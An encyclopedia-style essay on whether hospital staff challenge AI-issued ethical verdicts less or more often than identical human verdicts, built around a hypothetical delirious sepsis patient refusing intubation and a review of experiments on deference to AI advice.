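# Over-reliance on AI ethical judgements in clinical teams

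## How an AI's ethical verdict reaches a clinical team

Over-reliance on AI ethical judgements is a problem in bioethics and in the study of how people work with machines. Over-reliance means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong and the person could have found that out. The problem arises when an AI system gives hospital staff an ethical verdict, a statement of what ought to be done for a patient when values conflict. An ethical verdict differs from a diagnosis, which identifies what is wrong with the patient, and from a prediction, which estimates what will happen. A verdict is categorical when it presents an action as plainly right or wrong, with no stated doubt, conditions or competing considerations. The worry is that colleagues will object less often to a categorical verdict from an AI than to one from a person. Some researchers expect the reverse, because they think people dislike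 taking moral instruction from machines.

One hypothetical case can illustrate most of the argument. A man is in hospital with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and his breathing is failing. The doctors could intubate him, passing a tube into his windpipe so that a ventilator can breathe for him, but he refuses. He also has delirium, an acute confusion that can come and go within hours. He has left no written instructions, and his daughter says he would want the tube. His record contains the entry "Refusal valid. Do not intubate". The case has two versions, which differ only in whether a consultant (the senior doctor in charge of his care) or an AI system wrote that entry.

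The man's delirium makes this case hard. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* that the law protects the right of a patient with full decisional capacity to make an informed refusal, and they treat most other dilemmas as more controversial. Here nobody can be sure that the man had capacity, meaning roughly the ability to understand the choice and weigh it, when he refused. Intubation would override a competent adult if he had it, but if he lacked it, staff who follow the record may let him die because of words he would not have spoken with a clear head. The relevant facts may be known to someone other than whoever wrote the line in the record, such as a night nurse who heard him mistake the ward for his old workplace.

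### Who speaks and who stays silent

*What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* (Ulrich, Oh and colleagues, 2026) lists physicians, pharmacists, psychologists, social workers, dieticians and physical therapists among the people nurses work with. The members of these teams do not have equal say. In *End-of-life practices in 11 German intensive care units*, physicians initiated almost every decision to limit treatment, and nurses raised the subject first in only one case. Physicians discussed two-thirds of the decisions with nurses, and the study reports that they nearly always agreed, though some nurses may have disagreed without saying so. Nurses find it harder to voice criticism. In *Moral distress and positive experiences of ICU staff during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 37% of nurses felt that their unit lacked an open culture where people could easily criticise, compared with 13% of physicians.

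Speaking up means voicing a concern to colleagues, especially to someone of higher rank. Any claim that teams defer too much to an AI needs a figure for how much they already defer to people. *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students* (Violato, Witschen and colleagues, 2021) obtained one by observing 59 students of respiratory therapy and paramedicine. The students went one at a time into a simulated emergency in which an actor playing a senior doctor repeatedly failed to intubate a mannequin while its oxygen level fell. The actor brushed off questions and offers of help, and told most of the students that what happened was ultimately his responsibility. The researchers counted only direct challenges, such as telling him to stop. Thirty-eight students (64.4%) made one, and 21 (35.6%) never did.

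The researchers judged from the videos that every student realised the patient was in danger, and all of them had practised speaking up in class about three weeks before the simulation, so ignorance does not explain why some never challenged the doctor. Those students read the falling oxygen figures aloud an average of five times, compared with three for the students who challenged him, and asked whether he needed anything. But the participants were students facing a much more senior stranger, so the result may well overstate how often experienced staff hold back.

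Working clinicians often say they would speak up about a colleague's mistake. In *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, Schwappach and Gehring (2014) gave 1,013 Swiss oncology staff, mostly nurses, four written scenes in which a colleague makes an error or breaks a safety rule. Respondents said they were likely to speak up in 81% of their ratings. This share ranged from 45% for one version of a missed hand disinfection to 96% for one version of an unchecked prescription. In the two versions with the lowest shares, a senior doctor forgot to disinfect their hands. Staff in managerial posts were more likely than other staff to report a high likelihood of speaking up (odds ratio 1.71), although both groups judged the danger to the patient to be equally great.

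Rank does not always affect whether staff speak up. *Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* asked staff about the previous four weeks: 83% had voiced a concern at least once and 41% had kept one to themselves at least once, with no difference between higher and lower levels of the hierarchy. All three studies concern safety lapses, however, and staff may object to ethical verdicts less often, because a nurse who doubts that the man's refusal was valid has no falling number on a monitor to point to.

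Hospitals offer ethics consultations for this kind of doubt, in which trained people help staff, patients and families with a contested case, typically one about the end of life or about treatment that may be futile. Much of the work is conversation. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions* (Kusterbeck, 2024), Benjamin Krohmal, who directs a hospital ethics centre in Washington, says that talking to the patient, the representatives and the whole team very often resolves a disagreement that seemed entrenched, or reveals a fact that changes the answer. For the man with sepsis, a consultant ethicist would want to know why the daughter is so sure, what the night nurse heard, and what he says when he is lucid.

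Of the paediatric intensive care staff in Croatia who answered the survey in *Navigating the shadows*, 64.6% did not know whom to contact about an ethical dilemma and 82.3% had never contacted an ethics committee. Access to ethics support also differs between countries, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a 2023 review by Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues of the arguments for and against such use. One argument for it is that software is available on any terminal, including in small hospitals that have no ethicist.

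### The routes by which verdicts arrive

The simplest route is for a clinician to type the case into a large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and answers questions in ordinary language. Craig Klugman, a bioethicist whom Kusterbeck also interviewed, thinks clinicians may be tempted to do this instead of requesting a consultation. Alyx Arnett, writing for a trade magazine, reports that some health systems have built secure internal chatbots for documentation, messaging and some decision support. Arnett also reports that ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, ranks misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026. In *Current practices and perceptions of ChatGPT in gynecologic oncology*, 17.1% of respondents had used ChatGPT to prepare for tumour boards (meetings that plan cancer treatment) or to help with clinical decisions. That figure covers medical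 decisions in general, so it is unclear how many of the questions were ethical.

How a person phrases the question largely determines whether an LLM gives a categorical verdict. When Klugman tried Google's Gemini on invented cases in 2024, it recommended an ethics consultation every time and grew less certain as he added detail. By contrast, *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which five LLMs were given 60 ethics cases, three times each, and told to answer yes or no with a confidence rating and a reason. Of 900 planned outputs, 897 contained a valid yes or no; the other three were one model's refusals of a single case. The typical scenario was 18 words long, and the models' median confidence ranged from 0.75 to 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. The audit did not involve clinicians, but it shows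 how little effort it takes to get a flat verdict. A doctor who copies only the first line of such a reply into the record omits the confidence rating and the reason.

Other systems exist only to give ethical advice. The best documented is METHAD, a prototype that Meier and colleagues described in 2022. A user enters twenty parameters of a case, such as the expected effect of treatment on length and quality of life and whether the patient has capacity. These feed a network of 21 nodes joined by 54 weighted connections. Some nodes stand for features of the case and others for ethical principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and respect for autonomy. At each step, every node adds up its weighted inputs, converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1 using an S-shaped function, and passes that value on. Once the network settles, a final node gives the recommendation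 on a scale from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour). The developers obtained the weights by trial and selection, favouring those whose outputs came closest to human ethicists' answers in past cases.

Meier, Hein and colleagues explain on their project's web page, *METHAD*, that they turn a score between 0 and 1 into a verdict by counting 0.5 and above as approval and anything lower as advice not to proceed. Scores of 0.52 and 0.98 therefore produce the same verdict. The page also works through the case of a competent patient who refuses life-saving treatment. The score first rises because the medical benefit is large, then falls when the patient's capacity enters the calculation, and the final verdict is against the intervention. For the man with sepsis, somebody would have to enter a value for capacity before the calculation could start. That person would be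 answering the most doubtful question in his case, and a colleague who read only the verdict would not see that.

METHAD never became a hospital product. Meier said in *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* (2022) that his group had not set out to build a clinical tool that would replace human decision-making. An earlier adviser, MedEthEx, handled essentially one dilemma, the competent refusal of beneficial treatment, and also stopped at the prototype stage. In the August 2026 editorial *Reimagining Bioethics in the Era of AI Agents*, Stroud and Sharp describe a newer framework, BAIA, that applies several ethical theories to a case together, but they present its use for second opinions as a future possibility.

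Preference predictors estimate what a patient who cannot decide would have chosen. The Patient Preference Predictor would use the patient's characteristics and data on what similar people want, while a proposed "autonomy algorithm" would draw on health records and social media. Benzinger and colleagues classed both as conjectured, along with a similar tool for resuscitation decisions, but they searched the literature in September 2022 and would have missed any later deployment. The statement that a patient would probably accept intubation is a prediction. It becomes an ethical verdict when someone adds that the team ought to do what the patient would probably want, and people at the bedside may take that step without noticing.

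Stroud and Sharp list triage (sorting patients by urgency or priority) and clinical documentation among the current tasks of AI agents in healthcare. A triage order contains a judgement about whose need counts for more, but staff see a ranked list rather than an explicit ethical claim, which may make the judgement harder to notice and dispute. Documentation software could also convey ethical judgements. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, warns that AI-written notes may eventually suggest treatment approaches. A line like the one in the man's record could then appear without anyone having asked for it.

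In 2026, the AI systems in ordinary use are general-purpose chatbots and agents. Hospitals adopted them for other work, but they can also produce ethical verdicts. Dedicated ethics advisers are still prototypes and proposals.

### Informing, advising and deciding

The same AI software can inform a team, advise it or decide for it. It informs when it supplies only facts or estimates, such as that nurses noted disorientation on three of the man's last five checks. It advises when it recommends a course of action that a person must then adopt or reject. It decides when its output takes effect unless somebody stops it, as would happen if the entry in the record counted as a standing order.

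Almost everyone who writes on the subject wants AI only to inform and advise. Klugman said in 2022 that existing systems are only supposed to be decision aids. Ulrich and colleagues would treat AI as a resource for nurses and other professionals, who would justify their decisions when they depart from its recommendation. That condition creates extra work for clinicians only when they disagree with the AI. "Do not intubate" is also worded as an order, and a junior doctor who reads it at three in the morning may take it for one, even if it is only advice under hospital policy.

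In *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, Byrnes and Robinson (2025) respond to proposals to automate ethics consultations. They doubt that an AI's role would remain advisory. For its guidance to replace a consultation, they argue, the AI would need so much authority that staff could no longer act as a safeguard when a recommendation is morally wrong. This seems too strong as a general claim, since human consultants also have authority and people sometimes challenge them. Authority comes in degrees, and how much an AI's verdict carries needs to be measured. Hospital rules and liability, which determine who must answer for the outcome, will also affect it.

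### The intervention gap

Measurement requires a definition of what counts as a challenge. To intervene is to object aloud, ask for a second opinion, escalate the matter or stop the action. Private disagreement does not count, and neither would reading the oxygen figures aloud. The intervention gap is then a difference between two probabilities:

Intervention gap = P(intervene | human verdict) − P(intervene | identical AI verdict)

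The case and the wording must be identical, with only the source changed. A positive gap means that teams challenge the consultant more often than the AI, and a negative gap means the reverse. Klugman leans towards expecting a negative gap, since he thinks an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a person who has entered a note in the chart.

One possible cause of a positive gap is automation bias, a person's tendency to give an automated system's output more weight than the evidence for it warrants. The legal scholar Sara Gerke identified this bias in 2022 as a risk of AI tools for moral decisions. Because the gap compares how teams behave, it could also widen without anyone overrating the AI. For example, staff might keep quiet because they cannot tell whom to address.

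Suppose a consultant and an AI each issue 100 ethical verdicts, and each is wrong 20 times. Teams challenge 60% of the consultant's wrong verdicts and 10% of the right ones, but only 40% of the AI's wrong verdicts and 5% of its right ones. Twelve of the AI's wrong verdicts would then go unchallenged and could affect patients' care, compared with eight of the consultant's.

| Invented figures, per 100 verdicts | Consultant | AI |
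|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts challenged | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong verdicts left standing | 8 | 12 |
| Right verdicts challenged needlessly | 8 | 4 |
| All challenges | 20 | 12 |

The team challenges 20% of the consultant's verdicts and 12% of the AI's, a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap is 20 points for wrong verdicts and 5 for right ones. Over 100 verdicts, replacing the consultant with the AI removes eight challenges, of which four would have caught an error and four would have needlessly delayed a sound decision.

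A gap therefore does harm only through the wrong verdicts that go unchallenged because of it. If teams had challenged 60% of the wrong verdicts from each source, but challenged the AI's right verdicts less often than the consultant's, there would still be a positive gap, but no patient would be worse off. Researchers cannot tell whether a gap is harmful if they measure only how willing people are to object, without separating right verdicts from wrong ones. The amount of harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong, and the example assumes it is wrong as often as the consultant.

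Not all of the 12 wrong AI verdicts that teams accepted count as over-reliance, because in some cases nobody on the team may have been able to find the error. If teams challenged the AI as often as they challenge the consultant, they would still accept eight wrong verdicts in every hundred, so the man with sepsis would still be at risk.

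## The view that colleagues will defer to the AI

People who worry about deference expect a positive intervention gap, with teams challenging an AI less often than they would challenge a colleague who gives the same verdict. This can happen even if nobody on the team believes the AI is infallible. The strongest version of the view is that several ordinary reactions each make an objection a little less likely, and that people mostly do not notice these reactions in themselves. A nurse could still think the man with sepsis was too confused to refuse, yet not challenge the entry in his record.

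A small effect on each person can add up to a larger effect on the team. Suppose, for illustration, that four people are looking after the man, and each has a 30% chance of objecting to a wrong verdict from the consultant. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If each has only a 20% chance of objecting when the verdict comes from an AI, that chance falls to 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The gap is 10 percentage points for each person but 17 for the team. In practice, colleagues influence one another, and if all four always reacted alike, the team's gap would also be 10 points. Researchers have mostly measured how individuals respond, so their results give only a rough idea of what a team would do.

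### Why staff might hold back

An AI may seem at least as capable as a human expert, even on ethical questions. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared a *New York Times* ethics columnist's advice with advice on the same dilemmas from GPT-4, an LLM. The 187 raters, who included lay people, business students and a panel of scholars and clergy, found the two sources about equally useful, and 57% preferred the AI's advice when they had to choose.

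An AI may also seem more impartial than a person. The management researchers Chao and Choi ran six experiments with more than 2,500 students and working adults. Participants imagined that a manager or an AI system had settled a workplace dispute with a bonus or promotion at stake. When the decision went in their favour, they thought it fair regardless of who had made it. When it went against them, they thought it fairer if it came from the AI and were less inclined to question or appeal it. Chao and Choi attribute this to a belief that AI is less emotional than people. The difference disappeared when the researchers reminded participants that algorithms often reproduce human biases.

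An appeal is a form of intervention, so these experiments support a positive gap more directly than most. However, the participants only imagined the dispute, and they were judging decisions about themselves. An employee who misses a promotion may well suspect favouritism, but a nurse has less reason to suspect it when a consultant decides that a refusal is valid, so the AI would have less of an advantage.

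Advice can also relieve people of a painful choice. The man's team must either force a tube on someone who said no or watch his breathing fail. *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023) explains why people, though generally reluctant to take advice, might welcome it in an ethical dilemma. It argues that advice to act ethically can confirm what people already prefer and reduce their regret, while advice to act unethically can let them do so without thinking worse of themselves. Taking advice can also make people feel that the adviser shares the responsibility. An AI's entry that settles the man's case may bring all these comforts, and anyone who objects to it gives them up. But a consultant's entry offers the same relief, so staff might defer to either adviser for this reason. They would defer more to an AI only if it relieved them more than a colleague would.

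Shared responsibility might make that difference. Diffusion of responsibility means feeling less bound to act because another agent is present who could act or be blamed. Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, reports two experiments by Le, Burke and Bayliss. In the first, 123 people had to press a key to stop a growing shape before it turned red and cost them points. They played either alone or with Bobby, a smiling cartoon face that would stop the shape only if it grew dangerously large. Participants said they felt less in control of the outcome when Bobby could act. The second experiment, with 102 people, found the same result and added a condition in which Bobby could only watch. In that condition, participants felt as much in control as people playing alone.

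A less direct measure gave the opposite result. When Bobby could act, participants judged a short delay in the game to be shorter, which the researchers interpret as a stronger unconscious sense of having caused the outcome. The study had no human partner for comparison, so it cannot show whether a machine reduces felt control more than a colleague would. If the reduction in felt control carries over to hospitals, it applies mainly to systems that can act. An AI that only advises on intubation is more like Bobby when it only watches. Staff might feel less responsible if the AI's entry took effect as a standing order, or if they believed the software would alert someone when the man got worse.

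Weaker outrage could keep people from challenging an AI's decision even after they have recognised that it is wrong. In *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 176 people on a Chinese research platform three accounts of discrimination. One company rejected experienced applicants who lacked prestigious degrees, another mostly laid off staff over 35, and a third promoted almost no women. Half the accounts attributed the decisions to a human manager and half to an AI, with the wording otherwise unchanged. On seven-point scales, participants who read about the AI reported weaker moral emotions (4.24 against 5.32) and less willingness to act against the decision (4.00 against 5.15). The difference in willingness to act is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for such a small change in wording.

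This is an instance of moral judgement asymmetry, the finding that people judge the same decision differently when a machine rather than a human makes it. Hu and colleagues think people react less strongly to the machine because they see it as having less of a mind, with less ability to form intentions or to feel. They also review earlier research with similar results. For example, people were less dissatisfied with a robot pharmacist's prescription errors than with a human pharmacist's, and less willing to sign petitions against discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

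These participants were reacting to harm that had already happened, so they could only blame, punish or protest. The night nurse can still prevent the harm, and she may speak up out of worry for the patient even if she is not angry with whoever wrote the entry. Weaker outrage seems more likely to reduce complaints after the event than objections at the bedside, though no one appears to have compared the two.

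Finally, staff cannot question an AI about its motives as they could a colleague. Someone who doubts a consultant's verdict can ask why he reached it, and his answer may reveal a misunderstanding or a bad reason. Byrnes and Robinson imagine an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable medical reasons to give the patient. They argue that an LLM asked to justify the verdict of a separate ethics program would similarly give reasons that somebody might have for the verdict, rather than the ones that produced it.

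The obstetrician example also shows, though, that questioning a human colleague does not guarantee an honest answer. Colleagues can still press him, compare his story with what they know of him, and hold him to it later. But objecting to an AI could be easier than objecting to a colleague, because a junior doctor who crosses out an AI's verdict does not embarrass anyone senior or risk an awkward conversation the next morning.

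### What the experiments found

A direct test would show clinical staff identical ethical verdicts from an AI and from a human, and compare how often they intervened. Single searches of PubMed, a preprint archive and the web found no such experiment. A search this brief could have missed one, but for now the view that colleagues will defer to the AI rests on indirect evidence.

In the nearest clinical experiment, *Do as AI say*, physicians received diagnostic advice that supposedly came from either an AI or a human, and they often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice from either source. Such averages can hide opposite tendencies. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a 2025 survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, 26.8% tended to trust AI alerts too much and 32.2% resisted them. The survey measured intentions rather than behaviour, but it suggests the gap could be positive for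 some members of a team and negative for others.

Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues (2022), in *Capable but Amoral?*, came closer to measuring intervention on ethical questions. In a computer simulation, 428 members of the public played drone operators. Some delivered gas masks to people in the path of a toxic cloud, while others shot down a drone carrying a bomb towards a stadium and chose where it would fall. Each decision offered three options, such as an 83% chance of saving 34 people or a 51% chance of saving 87, and participants had 30 seconds to choose. Everyone made four decisions with a human expert and four with an AI expert. For some participants the expert only recommended an option, while for others the expert's choice stood unless they vetoed it. Having to veto the choice rather than accept a recommendation made no significant difference to how often participants followed the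 expert.

| Decision | Overrode the human expert | Overrode the AI | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 52% | −2 |
| Second | 49% | 55% | −6 |
| Third | 46% | 39% | +7 |
| Fourth | 43% | 38% | +5 |

Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that people accept an AI's recommendations and decisions more often than a human's. Their figures support this only for the last two decisions. Averaged over all four, participants overrode the human 47% of the time and the AI 46%. It is also hard to see how a paired test in a sample of 428 could give p = 0.454 for the six-point difference in the second decision but p < 0.001 for the five-point difference in the fourth.

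The change over time may matter more than the average. Between the first and last decisions, overrides of the AI fell by 14 points and overrides of the human by 7. The researchers made sure neither expert gave clearly bad advice, and participants may have relaxed as the experts proved reliable. Staff who use an AI for months without seeing it fail might relax in the same way. But because the experts gave no clearly bad advice, participants had no errors to catch, so the experiment cannot show over-reliance.

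Participants trusted the AI's abilities more than the human's (d = 0.52, where d is the difference in standard deviations), but they placed more moral trust in the human (d = 0.30). They were also much more likely to mark moral qualities such as sincerity as not applicable to the AI. People often say they distrust machines on moral matters, and Shryock (2025), in *People are skeptical of AI's role in moral decision-making, study finds*, reports that they favour human advisers even when the advice is identical. Yet this lower moral trust did not lead participants to override the AI more often overall in the drone simulation. A colleague who says that computers should not make moral decisions may still let an AI's judgement stand.

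The results on responsibility count against the idea that people feel less responsible when advised by an AI than by a human. Participants felt equally responsible for the outcome with either expert (d = 0.005). They held the AI much less responsible than the human expert (2.64 against 4.39 on a seven-point scale) and assigned some responsibility to its programmer and seller instead. However, the training had told participants that they were ultimately responsible, and hospital staff may not get such a clear message.

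Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, studied moral judgements rather than actions. They used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In one, a switch can divert it to a track where it will kill one person. In the other, it can be stopped only by pushing a large stranger off a bridge into its path. Before judging whether to sacrifice one life for five, participants read an argument for or against it. ChatGPT had written all the arguments, but half the participants were told that theirs came from a moral adviser.

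The researchers recruited 1,851 people in the United States and analysed the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice. The advice changed judgements in both dilemmas, and in the bridge case it reversed the majority view. The adviser's label made almost no difference. Advice labelled as the moral adviser's tended to have more influence in the bridge case, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054), and there was no sign of a difference in the switch case (p = 0.622). A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), found that the advice had an effect even without an argument.

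These results suggest that AI advice is influential, but not that there is a positive gap, because people followed the same words about as readily under the other label. They also come from December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release, when few people had much experience of its mistakes.

In the trolley experiment, Krügel and colleagues also asked participants whether they would have reached the same judgement without the advice, and 80% said yes. But the judgements they claimed they would have made still differed according to which advice they had read, so many of them must have been mistaken. Fewer participants, 67%, thought that the others would have made the same judgement without advice. If clinicians are equally unaware of an adviser's influence, asking them when an AI has swayed them will not reveal much, and they will have no reason to object to a verdict they have adopted as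 their own opinion.

The trolley participants read a single text from a stranger, whereas the 62 US military cadets in *Robots in the moral loop* (2025) first spent three months working with an adviser. The researchers assigned 41 of them to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human in the same role. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They chose once unaided, again after their adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

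After the first recommendation, 48.8% of the cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, compared with 47.6% of those with a human adviser. There were so few cadets that the true difference could be as large as 25 percentage points in either direction. The experiment does show that months of working with a machine need not make people more obedient to it than to a person. At most 8% of the written explanations included anything like "I was following the adviser", and several cadets with a robot adviser wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals.

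Of the 30 cadets who changed their answer after the first recommendation, 28 changed it again after the second. This offers some hope that a second opinion can undo bad advice, though the second recommendation was closer to what most cadets had wanted at the start and came from the same adviser. A night nurse who contradicts an AI would have to persuade colleagues without that advantage.

*When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, a 2026 study, examined what happens when a human and an AI disagree. It used a case that most people find hard to judge, in which an employee refuses to help a selfish colleague. In the first experiment, a human or AI manager called the refusal good or bad, and participants accepted the judgement equally readily from either. In the second, participants saw two opposing judgements side by side. They preferred the AI's judgement when the AI approved of the refusal and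 the human condemned it, but had no preference when the roles were reversed.

The researchers suggest that when a human approves of the refusal, people may suspect that person of endorsing retaliation, while the same approval from an AI looks like the impersonal application of a rule. They present this only as a possibility and did not measure what motives participants inferred. If they are right, an AI's lack of a visible motive makes people more willing to accept some of its verdicts but not others. For example, if a consultant stops treatment, staff might suspect a wish to free a bed, and might accept the same verdict more readily from software. They would not suspect this of a consultant who continues treatment, so software would have no advantage there.

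In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) studied what people say aloud, which makes their experiment especially relevant to intervention. They tested 165 people at a laboratory of the Russian bank Sberbank. Some participants joined a video call with six actors, who all gave the same unpopular answers to moral dilemmas. Others heard those answers from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, either with no explanation or with a sentence or two of justification. A control group answered alone. The other participants spoke their answer aloud after hearing the actors or the voice, then recorded an answer on an individual form.

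The AI's unexplained answers had much less influence than the group of people (d = 0.83). When the AI gave reasons, its influence did not differ significantly from the group's. An unexplained answer is the closest match to a categorical verdict, so this result counts against the claim that people defer most to a machine that states flatly what is right. But the study compared one AI with six people who all agreed. One consultant might have less influence than six strangers, or more if senior to everyone else present.

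The difference between spoken and written answers was even larger. With the human group, 56% of spoken answers differed from what participants wrote on their forms, compared with under 3% with the AI, whether or not it gave reasons. Participants often hid their disagreement from other people but hardly ever from the AI. One asked, "what is AI going to do to me?" Since private disagreement does not count as intervention, this points towards a negative gap. Staff may be more willing to speak up when they think an AI is wrong than when they think the consultant is.

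It also suggests that teams could fall silent for different reasons. Colleagues who keep quiet in front of a consultant may still disagree, and encouraging criticism in the unit could bring out their doubts. An AI that gives persuasive reasons may instead remove those doubts. Venerina and colleagues believe this happened to participants who heard the AI's reasoning, though they did not check whether the new opinions lasted after the session.

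### Byrnes and Robinson's dilemma

Hospitals could address the risk of deference by telling staff they are free to reject the AI's verdict. Byrnes and Robinson argue that this would not work, illustrating the problem with a case based on one author's experience as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old born with HIV was in hospital for minor treatment when he began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. The nurses were distressed by the danger to his health and by the thought of forcing him to take the medication.

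The hospital's ethicist explained that staff may sometimes override a distressed patient's refusal, especially if a single dose would save his life. This patient would need forced medication twice a day indefinitely, and the drugs could help him in the long term only if he cooperated. The discussion showed the nurses how his case differed from cases where force would be right, and they could then explain their decision to his family.

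Byrnes and Robinson imagine that the nurses had consulted an AI ethics program instead. Suppose first that the hospital treats the program's recommendations as optional. The nurses asked for help because they were unsure, and a bare recommendation does not help them understand the case. They will follow it only if they were already inclined to agree, so the consultation achieves nothing.

Now suppose the hospital treats the recommendations as binding, and the program's recommendation is to force the drugs on the patient. Staff have to comply, even if the recommendation results from a gap in the training data or a typing error in the case details. Nobody is likely to identify such a mistake, and the program may repeat it with later patients. The hospital could employ ethicists to check each recommendation, but they would have to review every case, which would remove the saving that made the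 program attractive.

An obvious objection is that a human ethicist's advice is not binding either, and nobody considers it pointless. Byrnes and Robinson reply that an ethicist offers reasons that staff have to answer if they want to do something else, and can respond to their answers. They add that staff know far more about the patient than they can enter into a program, which gives them grounds to discount its output, whereas an ethicist can learn those details by talking to them.

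These replies explain why a conversation with an ethicist is better than a bare recommendation, but they do not show that an optional recommendation is useless. That claim assumes that people will ignore advice they were not already inclined to follow, and the experiments contradict this. Participants in the trolley experiment were free to ignore ChatGPT, but its advice reversed the majority view in the bridge case. About half the cadets changed their answers after a recommendation they were free to reject.

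This does not make optional verdicts safe, because permission to disagree protects patients only if someone disagrees and acts on it. People who follow advice they are free to ignore may follow bad advice too, so the danger that Byrnes and Robinson associate with binding recommendations also exists when the hospital calls them optional.

Hospitals could also require teams that disagree with the AI's verdict to call a human ethicist, instead of either ignoring the verdict or obeying it. Klugman goes further in his interview with Kusterbeck, advising clinicians always to check an AI's ethical advice with a human ethicist and to use AI only if hospital policy allows it. Calling the ethicist only for disagreements would preserve some of the saving. If a team disputed 20 of every 100 verdicts, the ethicist would review 20 cases instead of 100. Byrnes and Robinson are therefore wrong to suggest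 that employing ethicists as a safeguard would make the program redundant.

Even so, this arrangement relies on staff to notice when the AI is wrong and to say so, which they are unlikely to do if the deference view is right. The ethicist would see the cases that somebody disputed, but not those in which the AI had persuaded the whole team.

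## The view that people resist moral verdicts from machines

Other research suggests that people hold machines to a stricter moral standard than they hold one another. If clinical staff do the same, they would probably challenge an AI's ethical verdicts more often than a consultant's, making the intervention gap negative. Bad verdicts would then do less harm when they came from an AI than from a consultant, but staff would also spend more time disputing good ones.

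The broad version of this view is that people dislike machines making moral decisions of any kind. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* attributes this finding to Bigman and Gray, who studied decisions about life and death. The narrower version, called moral judgement asymmetry, is that people judge machines and humans differently for some decisions but not others. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* defends the narrower version because a general aversion would lower approval of every machine decision, and experiments do not show that. For example, when two drunk people cause an accident at sea, participants condemn a rescue robot that saves them instead of an innocent third person, but they accept either choice from a human lifeguard.

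If the broad version is right, staff will be warier of all AI verdicts, whereas the narrower version implies that they will be warier of some and accept others as readily as a consultant's. People can also be more permissive towards machines than towards humans. Malle and colleagues found people more willing to let a robot than a human sacrifice one person to save four, but Komatsu and colleagues found that people applied the same norm to both.

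### Why a machine's verdict might carry less weight

Some of the reasons for this resistance come from people who may one day depend on such machines. For *Moral psychology of nursing robots* (2023), Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues interviewed 30 care home residents in southern Finland, aged 69 to 97. They first read the residents a story in which a robot nurse forces medicine on an unwilling patient. The residents saw the robot as cold and felt that nobody could negotiate with it. One pointed out that a human nurse could go back to the doctor and ask what the order meant. An 85-year-old man said he would trust a person over a robot because a person is "a mammal like me".

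Not everyone thought a human nurse would be better, and some found that version more unnerving because a human would know she was violating the patient's wishes. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot the nurse was a robot.

The complaint that machines are cold rests on the idea that they have no mind. In *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (2025), Myers and Everett link people's distrust of AI in moral matters to a belief that it has no inner experience. In *Moral psychological exploration of the asymmetry effect in AI-assisted euthanasia decisions* (2025), Laakasuo, Kunnari and colleagues speculate that people regard other humans as the experts on hard moral decisions because humans are familiar with the whole human condition.

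Doctors give a more practical reason. Van Cauwenberge and others interviewed 30 physicians about working with AI, in a study cited by Laakasuo and colleagues. The physicians were unwilling to accept an AI's decision without understanding the reasons for it, and they wanted the final say. People also doubt that an algorithm notices what is unusual about a particular patient.

Some of these reasons are likely to last longer than others. If staff resist because they doubt the machine's competence or its ability to explain its verdicts, a hospital could overcome that resistance by buying a better system. A better system will not change their minds if they object because the machine has never been ill or afraid.

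### A nurse with orders to medicate a patient

After the interviews, Laakasuo and colleagues ran four experiments with a similar story, set in 2035. A supervising doctor has told a nurse, who is either a human or a robot, to make sure a patient takes a medicine. The patient refuses it, and the nurse has reason to think it is not absolutely necessary. The nurse then either forces the medicine on the patient or respects the refusal. Participants rated the decision on ten seven-point items, such as whether it was morally right or inhumane. The paper reports 2,150 participants in total, although its main analyses cover 1,883.

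In the first experiment, 135 visitors to a Finnish public library rated forced medication about one point lower when a robot nurse did it than when a human nurse did. They approved equally of robot and human nurses who respected the patient's refusal.

The later experiments each changed one feature of the story. In one, with 981 online participants, the robot's penalty for forcing the medicine was 0.58 points when the nurse had a good record and 0.68 when the nurse kept making mistakes, so doubts about competence cannot explain it. In another, the patient died of a sudden illness the next day, which lowered approval of the nurse's decision, but the robot still lost more approval than the human for forcing the medicine. The same happened when the doctor giving the order was an AI.

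Participants in the Finnish experiments generally preferred nurses who respected the patient's refusal, whether human or robot. The exception was a human nurse with a poor record, whom they preferred to follow orders. *Ethics 4.0*, a separate study of a patient who refuses medication, also found that people judged a carer more favourably for putting the patient's autonomy first. In the Finnish experiments, though, respecting the refusal also meant disobeying the doctor, so participants may have valued the patient's autonomy or just liked nurses who question orders.

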